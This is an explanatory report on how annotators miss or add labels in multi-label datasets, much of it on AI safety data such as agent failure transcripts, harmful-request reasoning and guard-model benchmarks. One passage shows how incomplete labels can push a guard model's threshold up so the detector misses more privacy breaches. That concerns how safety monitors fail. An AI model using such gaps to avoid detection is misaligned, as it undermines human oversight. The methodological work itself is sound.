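Search agents leave much longer records. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,243 failed searches averaging 65,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 49,000 of them returned by the search tools. If four tokens make three words and a person reads 250 words per minute, one transcript would take more than three hours to read in full. Four researchers divided the collection, so reading a full share would have taken each about 1,000 hours.

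The annotators presumably read selectively, because a language model first proposed parts of each transcript that might contain the error, and the annotator then confirmed, corrected or discarded its suggestions. Only one person labelled each transcript, so no second set of labels could expose an oversight. Liang and colleagues also kept only failures for which an annotator could identify and justify the critical error, which excludes the cases where people were most likely to miss it.

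Each transcript has exactly one root cause, the earliest error that established the failure. In 45.9% of transcripts, that error came in the final third. An annotator who read from the beginning and stopped at the first questionable step would therefore often choose a step that was too early, but the published figures are not enough to determine how often this happened.

The best system that Liang and colleagues tested, which used GPT-5.5, named the exact step in 44.9% of transcripts and a step within the annotator's acceptable range in 58.7%. Because each transcript had only one annotator, it is hard to tell how many of the remaining answers were wrong and how many described a different real error. Models must also propose a repair, but a good repair earns no credit unless it addresses the error in the answer key.

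*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and gives one of 16 labels to every sentence in 1,018 records of models reasoning about harmful requests. A record contains 56 sentences on average, so it can have many labels, and an annotator can't finish after finding the first problem. The label can still depend on context, since a sentence such as "this activity is illegal" gets one label if the model goes on to refuse and another if it goes on to help. However, people labelled only 691 of the 56,931 sentences, and a language model labelled the rest.

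### Crowdworkers and harmful videos

*Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (Jo, Wesołowska and Wojcieszak, 2024) compares crowdworkers with GPT-4-Turbo on 19,422 videos, and illustrates how the verdict on whether a video is harmful and the choice of harm categories can be wrong in different ways. Each video could belong to several of six categories: misinformation, hate and harassment, addictive behaviour, clickbait, sexual content and physical danger. Three crowdworkers labelled each video, GPT-4-Turbo labelled it three times, and the majority answer counted in both cases. Trained students provided the reference labels. The F1 scores and category figures in the table are averages across classes.

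| Measure | Crowdworkers | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful videos flagged | 74.9% | 64.1% |
| Harmless videos flagged | 71.0% | 25.1% |
| Accuracy of the verdict | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| F1 of the verdict | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Precision on categories | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Recall on categories | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| F1 on categories | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The crowdworkers caught more of the harmful videos, but they also flagged harmless videos almost as often as harmful ones. They did much worse at identifying the type of harm, and missed about 80% of the categories in the reference labels. In 39% of the videos they voted harmful, no category received two votes.

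Taking a majority vote of the annotators' answers probably made the omissions worse. If three annotators work independently and are equally likely to notice every label, a reference recall of 0.195 corresponds to an annotator recall of about 0.28. This estimate is rough, but it is well below 0.5, the level above which majority voting improves recall.

Low effort is a plausible cause of the errors. Crowdworkers earned $2 for a task that included 25 videos and a screening test, and the median completion time was about 18 minutes, less than 45 seconds per video. Jo and colleagues suggest that the pay may have been too low, but also that workers without training confused neighbouring categories. They later raised the pay to $6 for a new sample of 800 videos, and the F1 on categories rose to 0.44. Half of those videos were clearly harmless, so the increase can't be attributed to pay alone.

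Some of the apparent omissions may be errors in the reference labels. Each video had one student labeller, who could skim it if it was longer than five minutes. When two students labelled the same videos, they agreed only 59% of the time on whether hate and harassment was present, although agreement rose to 85% after more training.

GPT-4-Turbo is long out of date, and a later check on 1,660 of the videos used newer models. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash-Lite reached F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.63 on categories, respectively, compared with 0.22 for the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers still flagged more of the harmful videos, at 79% compared with 71% and 74% for the two models.

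Jo and colleagues document many missed labels, but they don't compare videos that need one category with videos that need three. The other safety datasets described here don't report annotator recall by label count either.

### Benign prompts marked as harmful

Annotators can also mark harm where there is none. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on two small guard models from Astroware AI, describes a review of 1,420 prompts for which a model's label differed from an English benchmark's. The developers judged the benchmark wrong on 77% of the prompts that it labeled harmful and the model labeled safe, but on only 3% of those where the labels were reversed. The prompts labeled harmful in benchmarks included requests for a joke about men and for a plan for world domination.

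Very few of the prompts that annotators had labeled safe but the model flagged turned out to be harmful. If annotators had often missed harmful prompts, many of these should have been harmful, so this is evidence that annotators did not generally overlook harm.

The developers had an interest in this result, because correcting for the supposed benchmark errors reduced the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. They also judged each case by their own written rules, which they had used to generate the model's training data. Those rules concern requests for dangerous or illegal help and don't cover insults as such, which other datasets may count as harmful. A request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", another of the disputed prompts, could therefore be harmless under the developers' rules but harmful under another dataset's.

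The developers also reviewed only disagreements, so they would have missed any harmful prompt that both the annotators and the model had labelled safe. To their credit, they accepted that nearly all of the model's false alarms were its own errors, which did not improve its score. The 77% probably overestimates how often labels broke the benchmarks' own rules, but some of the examples are hard to defend as harmful under any rules.

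Even if the figure is right, it concerns verdicts, and omitting a category usually leaves the verdict unchanged. An annotator needs to notice only one problem to mark an item as harmful. Suppose they notice each problem with probability 0.6, independently of the others. They will notice at least one problem in 60% of items that have one and in 94% of items that have three, but they will miss 40% of the labels in both groups. Verdicts on harmful items can therefore become more reliable as the number of labels rises, even if the category lists stay incomplete.

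Annotators can also flag too many items as harmful and miss categories of harm in the same dataset. The crowdworkers who labelled the YouTube videos flagged most of the harmless ones as harmful and left out most of the categories that applied to the harmful ones.

### From an omitted harm to a higher threshold

Many guard models give each category a score, and their developers choose a threshold above which the model raises an alarm. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets a separate threshold for each label, favouring detection for high-risk categories and fewer false alarms for topics common in legitimate requests. If annotators miss a category that applies to items in the data used to set its threshold, correct alarms on those items count as false ones, and the developers may respond by raising the threshold.

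In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts contain a privacy breach, but annotators recorded only 600 of the breaches. The other 400 transcripts may still have the right overall verdict, because the annotators marked another problem, such as deception. For the privacy category, however, the answer key treats them as clean, along with the 9,000 transcripts that really are. Let *d* be the share of breaches that the detector catches and *f* its true false-alarm rate. If it catches recorded and unrecorded breaches equally often, then

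measured false-alarm rate = (9,000*f* + 400*d*) / 9,400

| Threshold | Breaches caught (*d*) | True false-alarm rate (*f*) | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Middle | 90% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| High | 70% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

Suppose the developers want to catch as many breaches as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. With accurate labels, they would choose the low threshold, and the detector would miss 50 of the 1,000 breaches. With the incomplete labels, only the high threshold appears to meet the limit, so they would choose that one and the detector would miss 300.

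Omissions of this kind leave measured recall accurate, so the developers would know that the detector catches only 70% of breaches. They would wrongly think that missing the other 30% was necessary to avoid false alarms. At the high threshold, 280 of the 325 apparent false alarms are real breaches. Even a perfect detector would have a measured false-alarm rate of 4.3% and so fail a limit of 4%.

The size of the effect depends on how common the harm is. If only 100 of the 10,000 transcripts contained a breach and annotators missed 40, the measured rate at the low threshold would be 5.4%, close to the true 5.0%. Harm is often far more common in safety test sets than in ordinary use. Half of ATBench's transcripts are unsafe, for example, and the students marked 78% of the YouTube videos as harmful.

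A detector that tends to miss the same breaches as the annotators would cause a different mistake. Suppose that, at the middle threshold, it catches 90% of the recorded breaches but only 30% of the unrecorded ones. Its measured false-alarm rate is 3.2%, which meets the limit, and it appears to catch 90% of breaches when it actually catches 66%.

When annotators mark too much as harmful, their labels push the threshold down instead. If they recorded all 1,000 breaches but also marked 300 clean transcripts by mistake, a perfect detector would appear to miss 23% of the labeled breaches. Developers who lowered the threshold to catch these apparent misses would get more false alarms.

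## Ways to collect more complete labels

A simple way to reduce missed labels is to ask a separate question about each label, so that an annotator who has found one that applies still has to consider the rest.

Asking about every label separately takes 30,000 questions for 1,000 items and a list of 30 labels. That much work is manageable when people can take in an item at a glance. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016), annotators answered a yes/no question about each of ten classes for 2,000 images, at 1.7 seconds per answer. Their recall was 0.95 and their precision 0.99. A faster interface, which showed each image for a tenth of a second, took about an eighth of the time but had a recall of 0.83.

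Longer items cost more because each separate question may need a fresh reading or viewing. For *Much Ado About Time*, crowd workers identified household activities in videos that lasted about 30 seconds and played at double speed. The researchers found that the time per viewing, in seconds, was roughly

14.1 + 1.15 × (number of questions)

At that rate, 30 questions about each of 1,000 videos would take 127 hours if annotators answered one question per viewing, but 13.5 hours if they answered all 30 after a single viewing. If an agent transcript takes half an hour to read, giving each of 30 questions to a different reader would take 15 hours of reading per transcript.

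Asking one question per viewing improved recall. Workers found 56.3% of the known activities this way, compared with 45.0% for workers who answered all 52 of the study's main questions at once. Recall fell most sharply once a form had more than about five to seven questions. But precision was lower with single questions, at 81.0% compared with 86.4%. Workers said they worried when all their answers were "no", and the researchers suspect that this led some to say "yes" too readily.

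### Several quick passes

The long form was so much faster that the researchers could give each video to several people and keep every activity that at least one of them marked.

| Questions per viewing | Passes | Minutes per video | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.1 | 66.7% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 6.2 | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| 52 | 3 | 3.8 | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| 52 | 5 | 6.3 | 85.3% | 81.2% |

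Five quick passes found far more activities than one careful pass and took slightly less time. If each pass found 45% of the activities independently of the others, five passes would find 95%. The actual share was lower, so workers probably tended to miss the same activities.

The recall figures cover only the activities already on record, an average of 3.7 per video. Many of these came from the scripts that the people in the videos were acting out, and they may be easier to notice than incidental actions. The full annotation raised the average to 9.0, and nobody knows what share of the additional activities a single pass would find.

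A cheaper option, suggested by survey experiments, is to keep all the questions on one form but require a "yes" or "no" to each. In surveys this produced more positive answers than a select-all list, but it made video labels worse. On a form with 26 questions, recall fell from 63.3% to 55.7%, precision fell from 88.8% to 84.6%, and the time rose from 1.6 to 2.2 minutes. The researchers concluded that workers were already trying hard and did better when they could concentrate on the video. Their instructions also told workers to tick a box if they had any doubt, which may have prevented many of the omissions that select-all lists cause in surveys.

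### Questions arranged in a hierarchy

A project can ask fewer questions if one answer settles several labels. If an image contains no animal, nobody needs to ask about dogs, cats and rabbits. *Scalable Multi-label Annotation* (Deng, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) turns this idea into a procedure for choosing the next question. Suppose a question covers *s* labels, and none of them apply to *n*₀ of *n* sample images. The question settles *s* × *n*₀ / *n* labels on average, because only a "no" settles anything. The procedure divides this number by the working time needed for a reliable answer and selects the question with the highest result.

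For example, asking about mammals with claws or fingers was a better first question than asking whether an image showed a living organism. The mammal question settled 12.0 labels in 3.0 seconds of work, or 4.0 per second, while the organism question settled 24.8 labels in 7.9 seconds, or 3.1 per second.

Deng and colleagues tested the procedure on 20,000 images and 200 kinds of object, in a simulation based on the speed and accuracy of real workers. It took between a sixth and a quarter of the time needed to ask about every kind of object in every image, and its F1 was about a point higher. However, the reference labels came from an early version of the same procedure, though with strict quality control. If a wrong "no" to a group question had removed a correct label from the reference labels, the test would not have counted the same omission as an error.

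Asking about groups of labels first saves more questions when fewer groups apply to an item. Suppose a project divides its 30 labels into six groups of five. Annotators answer six group questions about every item, then five questions about individual labels for each group they marked "yes".

| Groups that apply to each item | Questions for 1,000 items | Compared with 30,000 separate questions |
|---|---|---|
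| 1 | 11,000 | 63% fewer |
| 2 | 16,000 | 47% fewer |
| 3 | 21,000 | 30% fewer |
| 6 | 36,000 | 20% more |

A hierarchy therefore saves annotators the least work on items whose labels are spread across many groups, which will often be the items with the most labels. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method helps little when labels are numerous and unrelated.

The hierarchy also creates a new way to lose labels, because a wrong "no" to a group question removes every label in the group. If annotators have a 90% chance of recognising that a group applies, and then a 90% chance of finding the right label in it, recall is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

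### Six interfaces on one budget

In *Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations*, Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang (2023) compared label hierarchies with plain lists for annotating text. They collected over 18,000 annotations of paragraphs from anti-vaccination websites. The labels were five broad concerns, such as "health risks", divided into 19 specific ones. The six interfaces they tested each had the same total budget, and three of the researchers supplied the reference labels. The figures below are for individual workers, before any voting.

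| Interface | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, plain list | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| One person, whole hierarchy | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| List split at random between people | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| List split into related groups | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| One branch of the hierarchy per person | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Broad concerns first, then details where needed | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

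Giving each person a short list of related labels raised recall from 0.54 to 0.71 and lowered precision only slightly. Random groups of labels also raised recall, but precision was about half that of the plain list. People may need to see similar labels side by side to tell them apart. For instance, a worker who sees "poor quality" next to "lacking quantity" can better judge which criticism of vaccine research a paragraph makes.

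Workers selected 1.5 labels per paragraph when the list of labels was split across screens and 0.9 when they saw the whole list at once. Stureborg and colleagues suggest that people forget labels on a long list and also want to select something on every screen. Wanting to select something would lead workers to add false labels as well as recover missed ones.

In two of the study's interfaces, one person did everything, working from either a hierarchy of labels or a plain list. On the labels that the researchers had agreed on immediately, workers had an F1 of 0.58 with either interface. On those that the researchers had agreed on only after discussion, workers who saw the hierarchy scored 0.40 higher, the largest difference in the study. This is weak evidence that hierarchies prevent omissions, because the researchers made the comparison after collecting the data, only 17 people used these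 two interfaces, and the advantage on difficult labels came largely from precision rather than recall.

The choice of interface mattered less when three people's answers were combined. With a majority vote, the highest F1 was 0.70, when each worker saw the whole hierarchy. The highest recall, 0.92, came from splitting the list into related groups and accepting every label that anyone marked. Stureborg and colleagues didn't test a separate yes/no question for each label, because they estimated it would cost 8.8 times as much as the two-stage interface.

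### Candidate labels to accept or reject

Even a hierarchy is hard to use with 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog. A project can instead propose a few likely labels for each item and have annotators judge only those. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, did this for 10,000 ImageNet photographs in three steps:

1. They collected the five most probable labels from each of ten models and added the original label, which gave about 14 different candidates per image.
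2. Annotators judged whether each candidate, shown on its own, applied to the image. Usually fewer than five candidates per image received many votes.
3. Other annotators saw the remaining candidates together, chose one label for each separate object, and marked the main object.

More than a fifth of the images contained objects from several classes. In 650 of these 2,156 images, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the original label.

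The second step shows that false labels in this method come mainly from having people judge candidates one at a time. For nearly 40% of the images, people judging this way chose another label at least as often as the original one, and they sometimes accepted as many as ten classes for a single object. They selected far fewer when they had to choose among the candidates together.

Labels that nobody proposes stay missing. If the candidates include a share *c* of the correct labels and annotators accept a share *a* of those, then

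*r* = *c* × *a*

If the suggestions shown to annotators include 80% of the correct labels (*c* = 0.8) and annotators accept 95% of those (*a* = 0.95), reference recall is 0.76. Hiring more annotators could raise it to 0.80 at most, because the other 20% of the labels are never suggested. Annotators could add labels of their own, but DocRED's annotators had that option and supplied only about 2% of the relations missing from the suggestions.

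If the number of candidate labels is fixed, recall can fall as items need more labels. A system that always proposes five labels can include every correct label for an item that needs three, but at most half of them for an item that needs ten. Annotators would then appear to do worse on items with many labels even if they judged every candidate perfectly. Using ten models to propose candidates, as Tsipras and colleagues did, loosens this limit.

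### Suggestions from a language model

With pre-annotation, a model fills in the whole answer and a person corrects it. This should help with the problem of annotators stopping too early, since they see labels they might never have looked for. But they may accept wrong suggestions and overlook labels the model missed.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested the effect of showing AI-suggested labels to crowd workers. The 410 workers labelled quotes from community discussions, and the main experiment used 200 quotes about health and vaccination. Some workers saw no suggestions. The others saw GPT-4's labels as a list with no source given, as a list attributed to AI, or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quote, and the researchers kept a label if at least three of the five chose it.

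Without suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on the format. Full agreement among the five workers on GPT-4's labels rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance. A project that measured quality by agreement would have recorded a large improvement, but the workers may only have been following the same suggestions.

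GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

The suggestions also made some labels much more common. Unassisted workers applied the label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data to four quotes, while workers who had seen GPT-4's list applied it to 19. Either the first group overlooked 15 quotes or the second accepted a broader meaning of the label. The experiment had no independent answer key, so its results don't show which group was more accurate.

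Suggestions didn't save time either. Workers averaged 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident, but they failed the attention checks about as often as those who didn't.

### Answering before seeing the suggestions

An annotator can also label an item alone, save the answer, and only then see the model's labels. Suppose the annotator finds 60% of the correct labels, the model finds 80%, and their misses are independent. If the annotator then accepts every correct label the model adds, together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 92%. An annotator who starts from the model's answer and adds nothing can't get beyond 80%. If the two tend to miss the same labels, the gain from combining them is smaller.

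Gao and colleagues used this order at Duolingo to keep the model's answers from influencing people's first judgments. The senior expert who checked a selection of their labels kept each one unless there was clear evidence against it. That rule protects against persuasive mistakes by the model, but it may also leave some omissions uncorrected when the evidence for a missing label is subtle.

Saving people's first answers lets the project count how many labels they added after seeing the model's answers and check how many of those additions were right. This comparison isn't possible with pre-annotation, where people see the model's labels from the start and never give an unassisted answer.

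Labeling without a model's suggestions can take longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 answered yes or no for each of 24 emotion and tone labels on Polish texts, and two people checked its answers. When they labeled texts without seeing the model's answers, they took about 50% longer and agreed only slightly less, so the researchers went back to showing the answers.

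Their trial covered only about 40 texts and measured agreement, not accuracy. The annotators agreed with the model slightly more than with each other, but they mostly corrected its answers instead of writing their own. Annotators saved time in one study but not in the other, so a project would do well to time both procedures on its own material before it gives up independent answers.

### When a model writes the answer key

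Some projects reduce human work further by having people review only the items on which a model disagrees with another source of labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) checked 640 existing labels on whether a text was consistent with its source. They combined the answers of four language models, and where the combined answer differed from the original label, two experts reviewed the item without seeing either answer.

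Depending on the dataset, between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different label, they were right over two thirds of the time. Correcting the labels raised the measured performance of language models by up to 15%. Having experts review the items where models confidently choose a different label is an efficient way to find errors. Hiding both the original label and the model's label protects the experts from anchoring.

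However, the experts don't check labels on which the models and the original annotators agree, so any mistakes shared by the models and annotators stay in the answer key. The review can therefore raise the combined models' measured accuracy but cannot lower it.

In a multi-label task, building the answer key by having experts review labels from annotators and a model favours that model, even if the experts make no mistakes. Suppose a test set has 1,000 correct labels. The annotators find 600 and model A finds 800, with independent misses and no false labels. The experts accept every label that either found, so the key contains 920 labels and lacks the 80 that both missed. Model B also finds 800 correct labels and no false ones, but its misses are independent of A's and the annotators'.

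| | Labels found | Found labels that are in the key | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 | True F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 800 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Model B | 800 | 736 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The key includes every label that A found but omits 64 of B's correct labels, which therefore count as errors. A newer version of A that labels similarly would share much of this advantage. Models from different companies can also label more like each other than like people. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Llama 3.1 had an F1 of 0.44 against the unassisted human labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's answers.

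Using several models to write the answer key makes it less dependent on any one of them, but labels that all the models omit still go unreviewed, as in Mo and colleagues' safety conversations. Reviewers could find these omissions by labelling from scratch a random sample of the items on which all the models agreed.

In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a model to correct human labels for emotions and moral themes without a person deciding each case. They put a text and its human labels into the prompt as a worked example, then asked the model to label the same text again. Because the model could copy the labels from the prompt, they treated a failure to copy as a sign that the labels were unreasonable and replaced them with the model's own. When they supplied random labels instead, the more capable models often failed to copy them and gave answers closer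 to the original human labels.

That result suggests the method can catch labels that make no sense for a text. Subtle emotions that most readers would miss are harder to catch, because the method relies on which labels the model already rates as plausible. Smaller classifiers scored higher on the corrected datasets, but that may only be because labels written by a model are easier for another model to predict.

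Models that review labels can also anchor on earlier judgments. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed models an earlier judgment along with the material to assess. On a classification task with human reference labels, seeing the earlier judgment blocked 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of correct judgments to the wrong label shown. Telling the models to disregard the earlier judgment improved accuracy on this task but didn't reduce the overall bias in the main experiment. Like a person, a model asked to check an answer key should therefore label the items before it sees the key.

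### Choosing a remedy for the cause

If annotators stop after their first find, the most promising remedy is to divide the list into short groups of related labels and give each group to a different person. The person checking the hotel transcript for a privacy breach then won't stop because they have already found deception. If the items take too long for that many people to read closely, several people can go through the whole list quickly, and a reviewer can check every label that any of them marked. Requiring a "yes" or "no" for each label has less support, given the drop in recall on videos. Projects that ask for an explanation of every label could collect the labels first and the explanations later, since people in Beck and colleagues' experiment reported fewer errors when they had to do extra typing.

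Annotators who don't know the label list well need to see the relevant labels while they work. A hierarchy or a list of candidates shows them these labels, and suggestions from a model can remind them of labels they have forgotten. To limit anchoring, annotators can give their own answers before they see the suggestions.

Unclear definitions need a different solution, because an annotator can consider every label and still not know which ones apply. Suggestions may hide this problem by leading annotators to the same answer. Gao and colleagues instead used a model to summarise patterns in up to 50 examples with each label and 50 without it, separately for each language. Experts then used the summaries to write more detailed guidelines. When annotators later flagged borderline cases, such as "I was vegetarian 10 years ago", the team discussed them and clarified the rules. The team also split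 the nine labels into two batches to make the work more manageable.

None of the tests of these remedies reports recall by label count, so their effect on items with many labels is unknown. The vaccine paragraphs provide little evidence because only about 3% of the specific labels that workers considered applied, fewer than one per paragraph. The videos had nine activities each on average, but the published recall figures combine videos with few activities and videos with many. A remedy could raise average recall by ten points through gains on items with one or two labels without reducing the losses at *k* = 6.

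## Estimating missed labels and correcting the score

Evaluators can estimate how many labels an existing benchmark is missing and adjust the scores, even though they can't change how it was labeled. Projects usually report how much their annotators agreed, but agreement is a poor guide to how many labels they missed.

Suppose a label applies to 200 of 1,000 transcripts. Two annotators both mark it on the same 100 obvious cases and miss the same 100 subtle ones. They agree on every transcript, so their Cohen's kappa is 1, although each has a recall of only 0.5. Two more careful annotators each find 90% of the cases, independently of each other. They disagree on about 36 transcripts, so their kappa is lower, at 0.88, even though each of them misses only 20 cases instead of 100.

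### Agreement on empty boxes

Most labels don't apply to most items, so annotators often agree by leaving the same labels blank. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives a small example in which three annotators checked four sentences from news articles for 31 kinds of bias. On one sentence, the first annotator marked two kinds of bias, and the other two marked only other kinds. Pairs of annotators still agreed on an average of 89% of the yes-or-no decisions about labels.

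Agreement coefficients are supposed to correct for easy matches like these. Many have the form

(*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

where *A*ₒ is the observed agreement and *A*ₑ is a baseline. In the pooled version, the baseline for a label that annotators tick with frequency *p* is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², the agreement expected if they ticked it at random at that rate. Another coefficient, AC1, uses 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is close to zero for rare labels. Annotators never used 20 of the 31 labels in the example, and the table shows what happens when those labels are left out.

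| Labels counted | Matching boxes | Pooled coefficient | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 0.914 | 0.232 | 0.903 |
| The 11 that someone used | 0.758 | 0.232 | 0.646 |

The annotators ticked so few boxes that AC1 could not have fallen below 0.83, however they had distributed their ticks, so their score of 0.90 is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. When simulated annotators ticked each label at random with 20% probability, AC1 averaged 0.53 and the pooled coefficient was about zero.

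Menzner and Leidner think the choice of coefficient depends on the task. They argue that matching blanks are informative if annotators considered every label, as an aircraft engineer does with a checklist of possible defects. An annotator who ticks the first label and submits the form hasn't considered the rest. Marchal, Scholman and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-Label Annotations*, doubt that anyone considers every label in a list of 40 or more. They think annotators probably consider only the few that seem most likely.

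Marchal and colleagues studied a measure that ignores blanks and counts two annotators as agreeing if they share at least one label. Agreement by chance becomes more likely as people give more labels. With five equally common labels, two people who each choose one at random will match 20% of the time. If each chooses two, they will share at least one 70% of the time, because only three of the ten possible pairs avoid both of the other person's labels. Marchal and colleagues estimate chance agreement by simulating annotators who pick labels at random, at the same frequencies as the real ones. In a task with five labels, an observed agreement of 75% gives a chance-corrected coefficient of 0.69 if every item has one label, but only 0.17 if every item has two.

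Even with this correction, the measure can hide omissions. Two experts labelled how each of 884 sentences related to the preceding text, choosing one or two of 19 relations. They shared a label on 79% of the items, for a corrected agreement of 0.68. But one expert gave a second label to 65.5% of the items and the other to only 11.4%. When Marchal and colleagues compared the full sets of labels with a corrected F1, agreement dropped to 0.50. The expert who gave fewer second labels may have missed many, or the other may have added too many, and no agreement measure can establish which.

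Evaluators can avoid counting skipped items as disagreement. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) did this for the Hemingway passages, most of which one annotator had left blank. The form had a separate "no emotion" option, so they treated this person's blanks as missing answers. For each emotion, they calculated the share of votes among only the annotators who had labelled the passage. If one person marks sadness, another marks only fear and the third leaves the passage blank, sadness gets half of the votes instead of a third.

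This correction works for passages that an annotator skipped entirely, but not for incomplete answers, where any missing emotion still counts as a "no". The same annotator gave a second emotion for only 13 passages, while the other two did so for 1,258 and 1,200.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

The overlap between two annotators' answers can be used to estimate how many labels both of them missed. Suppose they label the same transcripts independently, and a reviewer removes any false labels. The first annotator has 40 correct labels and the second has 36, with 30 in common. The first therefore found 30 of the second's 36 labels, or 83%. If the first annotator's recall on all the correct labels is also 83%, the total is

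40 / (30/36) = (40 × 36) / 30 = 48

Together the annotators found 40 + 36 − 30 = 46 different labels, so about two are missing even from their combined answers.

Ecologists call this method capture–recapture, because they use it to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to an 1896 estimate of the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord. They derived a more accurate formula for two people who each try to find everything. If the two find *n*₁ and *n*₂ items, with *m* in common, then

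expected number missed = (*n*₁ − *m* + 1)(*n*₂ − *m* + 1) / *m*

For the two annotators, this gives 2.6 missed labels with a standard deviation of 2.1, so the real number could easily be zero or five. Webster and Kemp also applied the formula to a medical literature review in which two people had found 177 and 265 relevant papers, with 171 in common, for a total of 271. The estimated number of papers they both missed was about four.

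False labels make the estimate too high. If each annotator had also added four false labels, all different, and nobody had removed them, the calculation would be 44 × 40 / 30, or about 59 labels instead of 48. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applied the method to links between parts of a computer-checked proof, states that when one of the two lists is perfect, false entries in the other multiply the estimate by one over that list's precision. It also describes an early use of capture–recapture in software engineering, to estimate how many defects inspectors had missed in a design. That task is much like looking for errors in a transcript. However, nobody knew the true number of defects in the 13 inspections, so the inspections couldn't show whether the estimates were right.

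### Labels that both annotators miss

The method assumes that every label is equally easy to find and that the annotators work independently. Suppose the transcripts also contain 32 subtle labels that neither annotator notices. The true total is then 80, but the annotators still have 40 and 36 labels with 30 in common, so the estimate is still 48. The evaluator would conclude that the union contains 96% of the correct labels when it contains only 58%.

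The estimate is also too low if the subtle labels are merely hard to find. Suppose each annotator finds each of 50 obvious labels with probability 0.9 and each of 50 subtle ones with probability 0.3.

| Labels | First annotator | Second annotator | In common | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 45 | 45 | 40.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Subtle | 15 | 15 | 4.5 | 50 | 50 |
| All together | 60 | 60 | 45 | 80 | 100 |

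The two annotators have 75 different labels between them, so the evaluator would think that five were missing instead of 25. Estimating the total separately for obvious and subtle labels gives the right answer. In practice, an evaluator can't sort labels by subtlety but can make a separate estimate for each entry on the label list. This would help with data like Luan and colleagues', where most of the labels that all three annotators missed were of one type. But the overlaps may then be too small for a reliable estimate, and the estimate would still leave out labels that nobody ever finds.

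Webster and Kemp still consider a lower bound better than no estimate. The estimate is a lower bound only if the annotators tend to find the same labels. If one annotator starts at the beginning of a long transcript, the other starts at the end, and both stop early, they will have few labels in common and the estimate will be too high.

Public health researchers have the same difficulty when they compare registers of illness or death. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that the same doctors often supply data to both the hospital database and the disease registers, so cases missing from one are likely to be missing from the other. It recommends using at least three sources, because independence can't be checked with only two. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which compares registers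 of deaths at work in Norway, repeats a warning that neither assumption can be tested directly. Annotators who trained together, or who saw the same model's suggestions, are also likely to miss the same labels.

Running one language model twice doesn't provide two independent searches either. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge ten times whether each answer in a test matched a reference answer. The number of independent judgments that *N* repeated ones are worth is

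*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between judgments of the same item. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, *ρ* ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A statistical method that assumed independence underestimated the models' total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. These were yes/no judgments, but a model that overlooks a label once will probably overlook it again.

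### An audit by label count

A more reliable approach is to have experts relabel a random sample of items from scratch, checking every label on the list. If items with many labels are rare, a simple random sample will contain few of them. The evaluator can instead divide the benchmark into groups by label count, sample each group separately, and rescore the model on the audited items. The corrected score for the whole benchmark is

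*S* = Σ *W*_g × *s*_g

where *W*_g is the share of all items that belong to group *g* and *s*_g is the model's average score on the audited items in that group.

In an invented benchmark of 1,000 items, 800 need one or two labels and 200 need more. Experts relabel 100 items from each group.

| Group | Share of items | Score with original labels | Score with audited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels | 80% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
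| Many labels | 20% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Whole benchmark | 100% | 0.84 | 0.89 |

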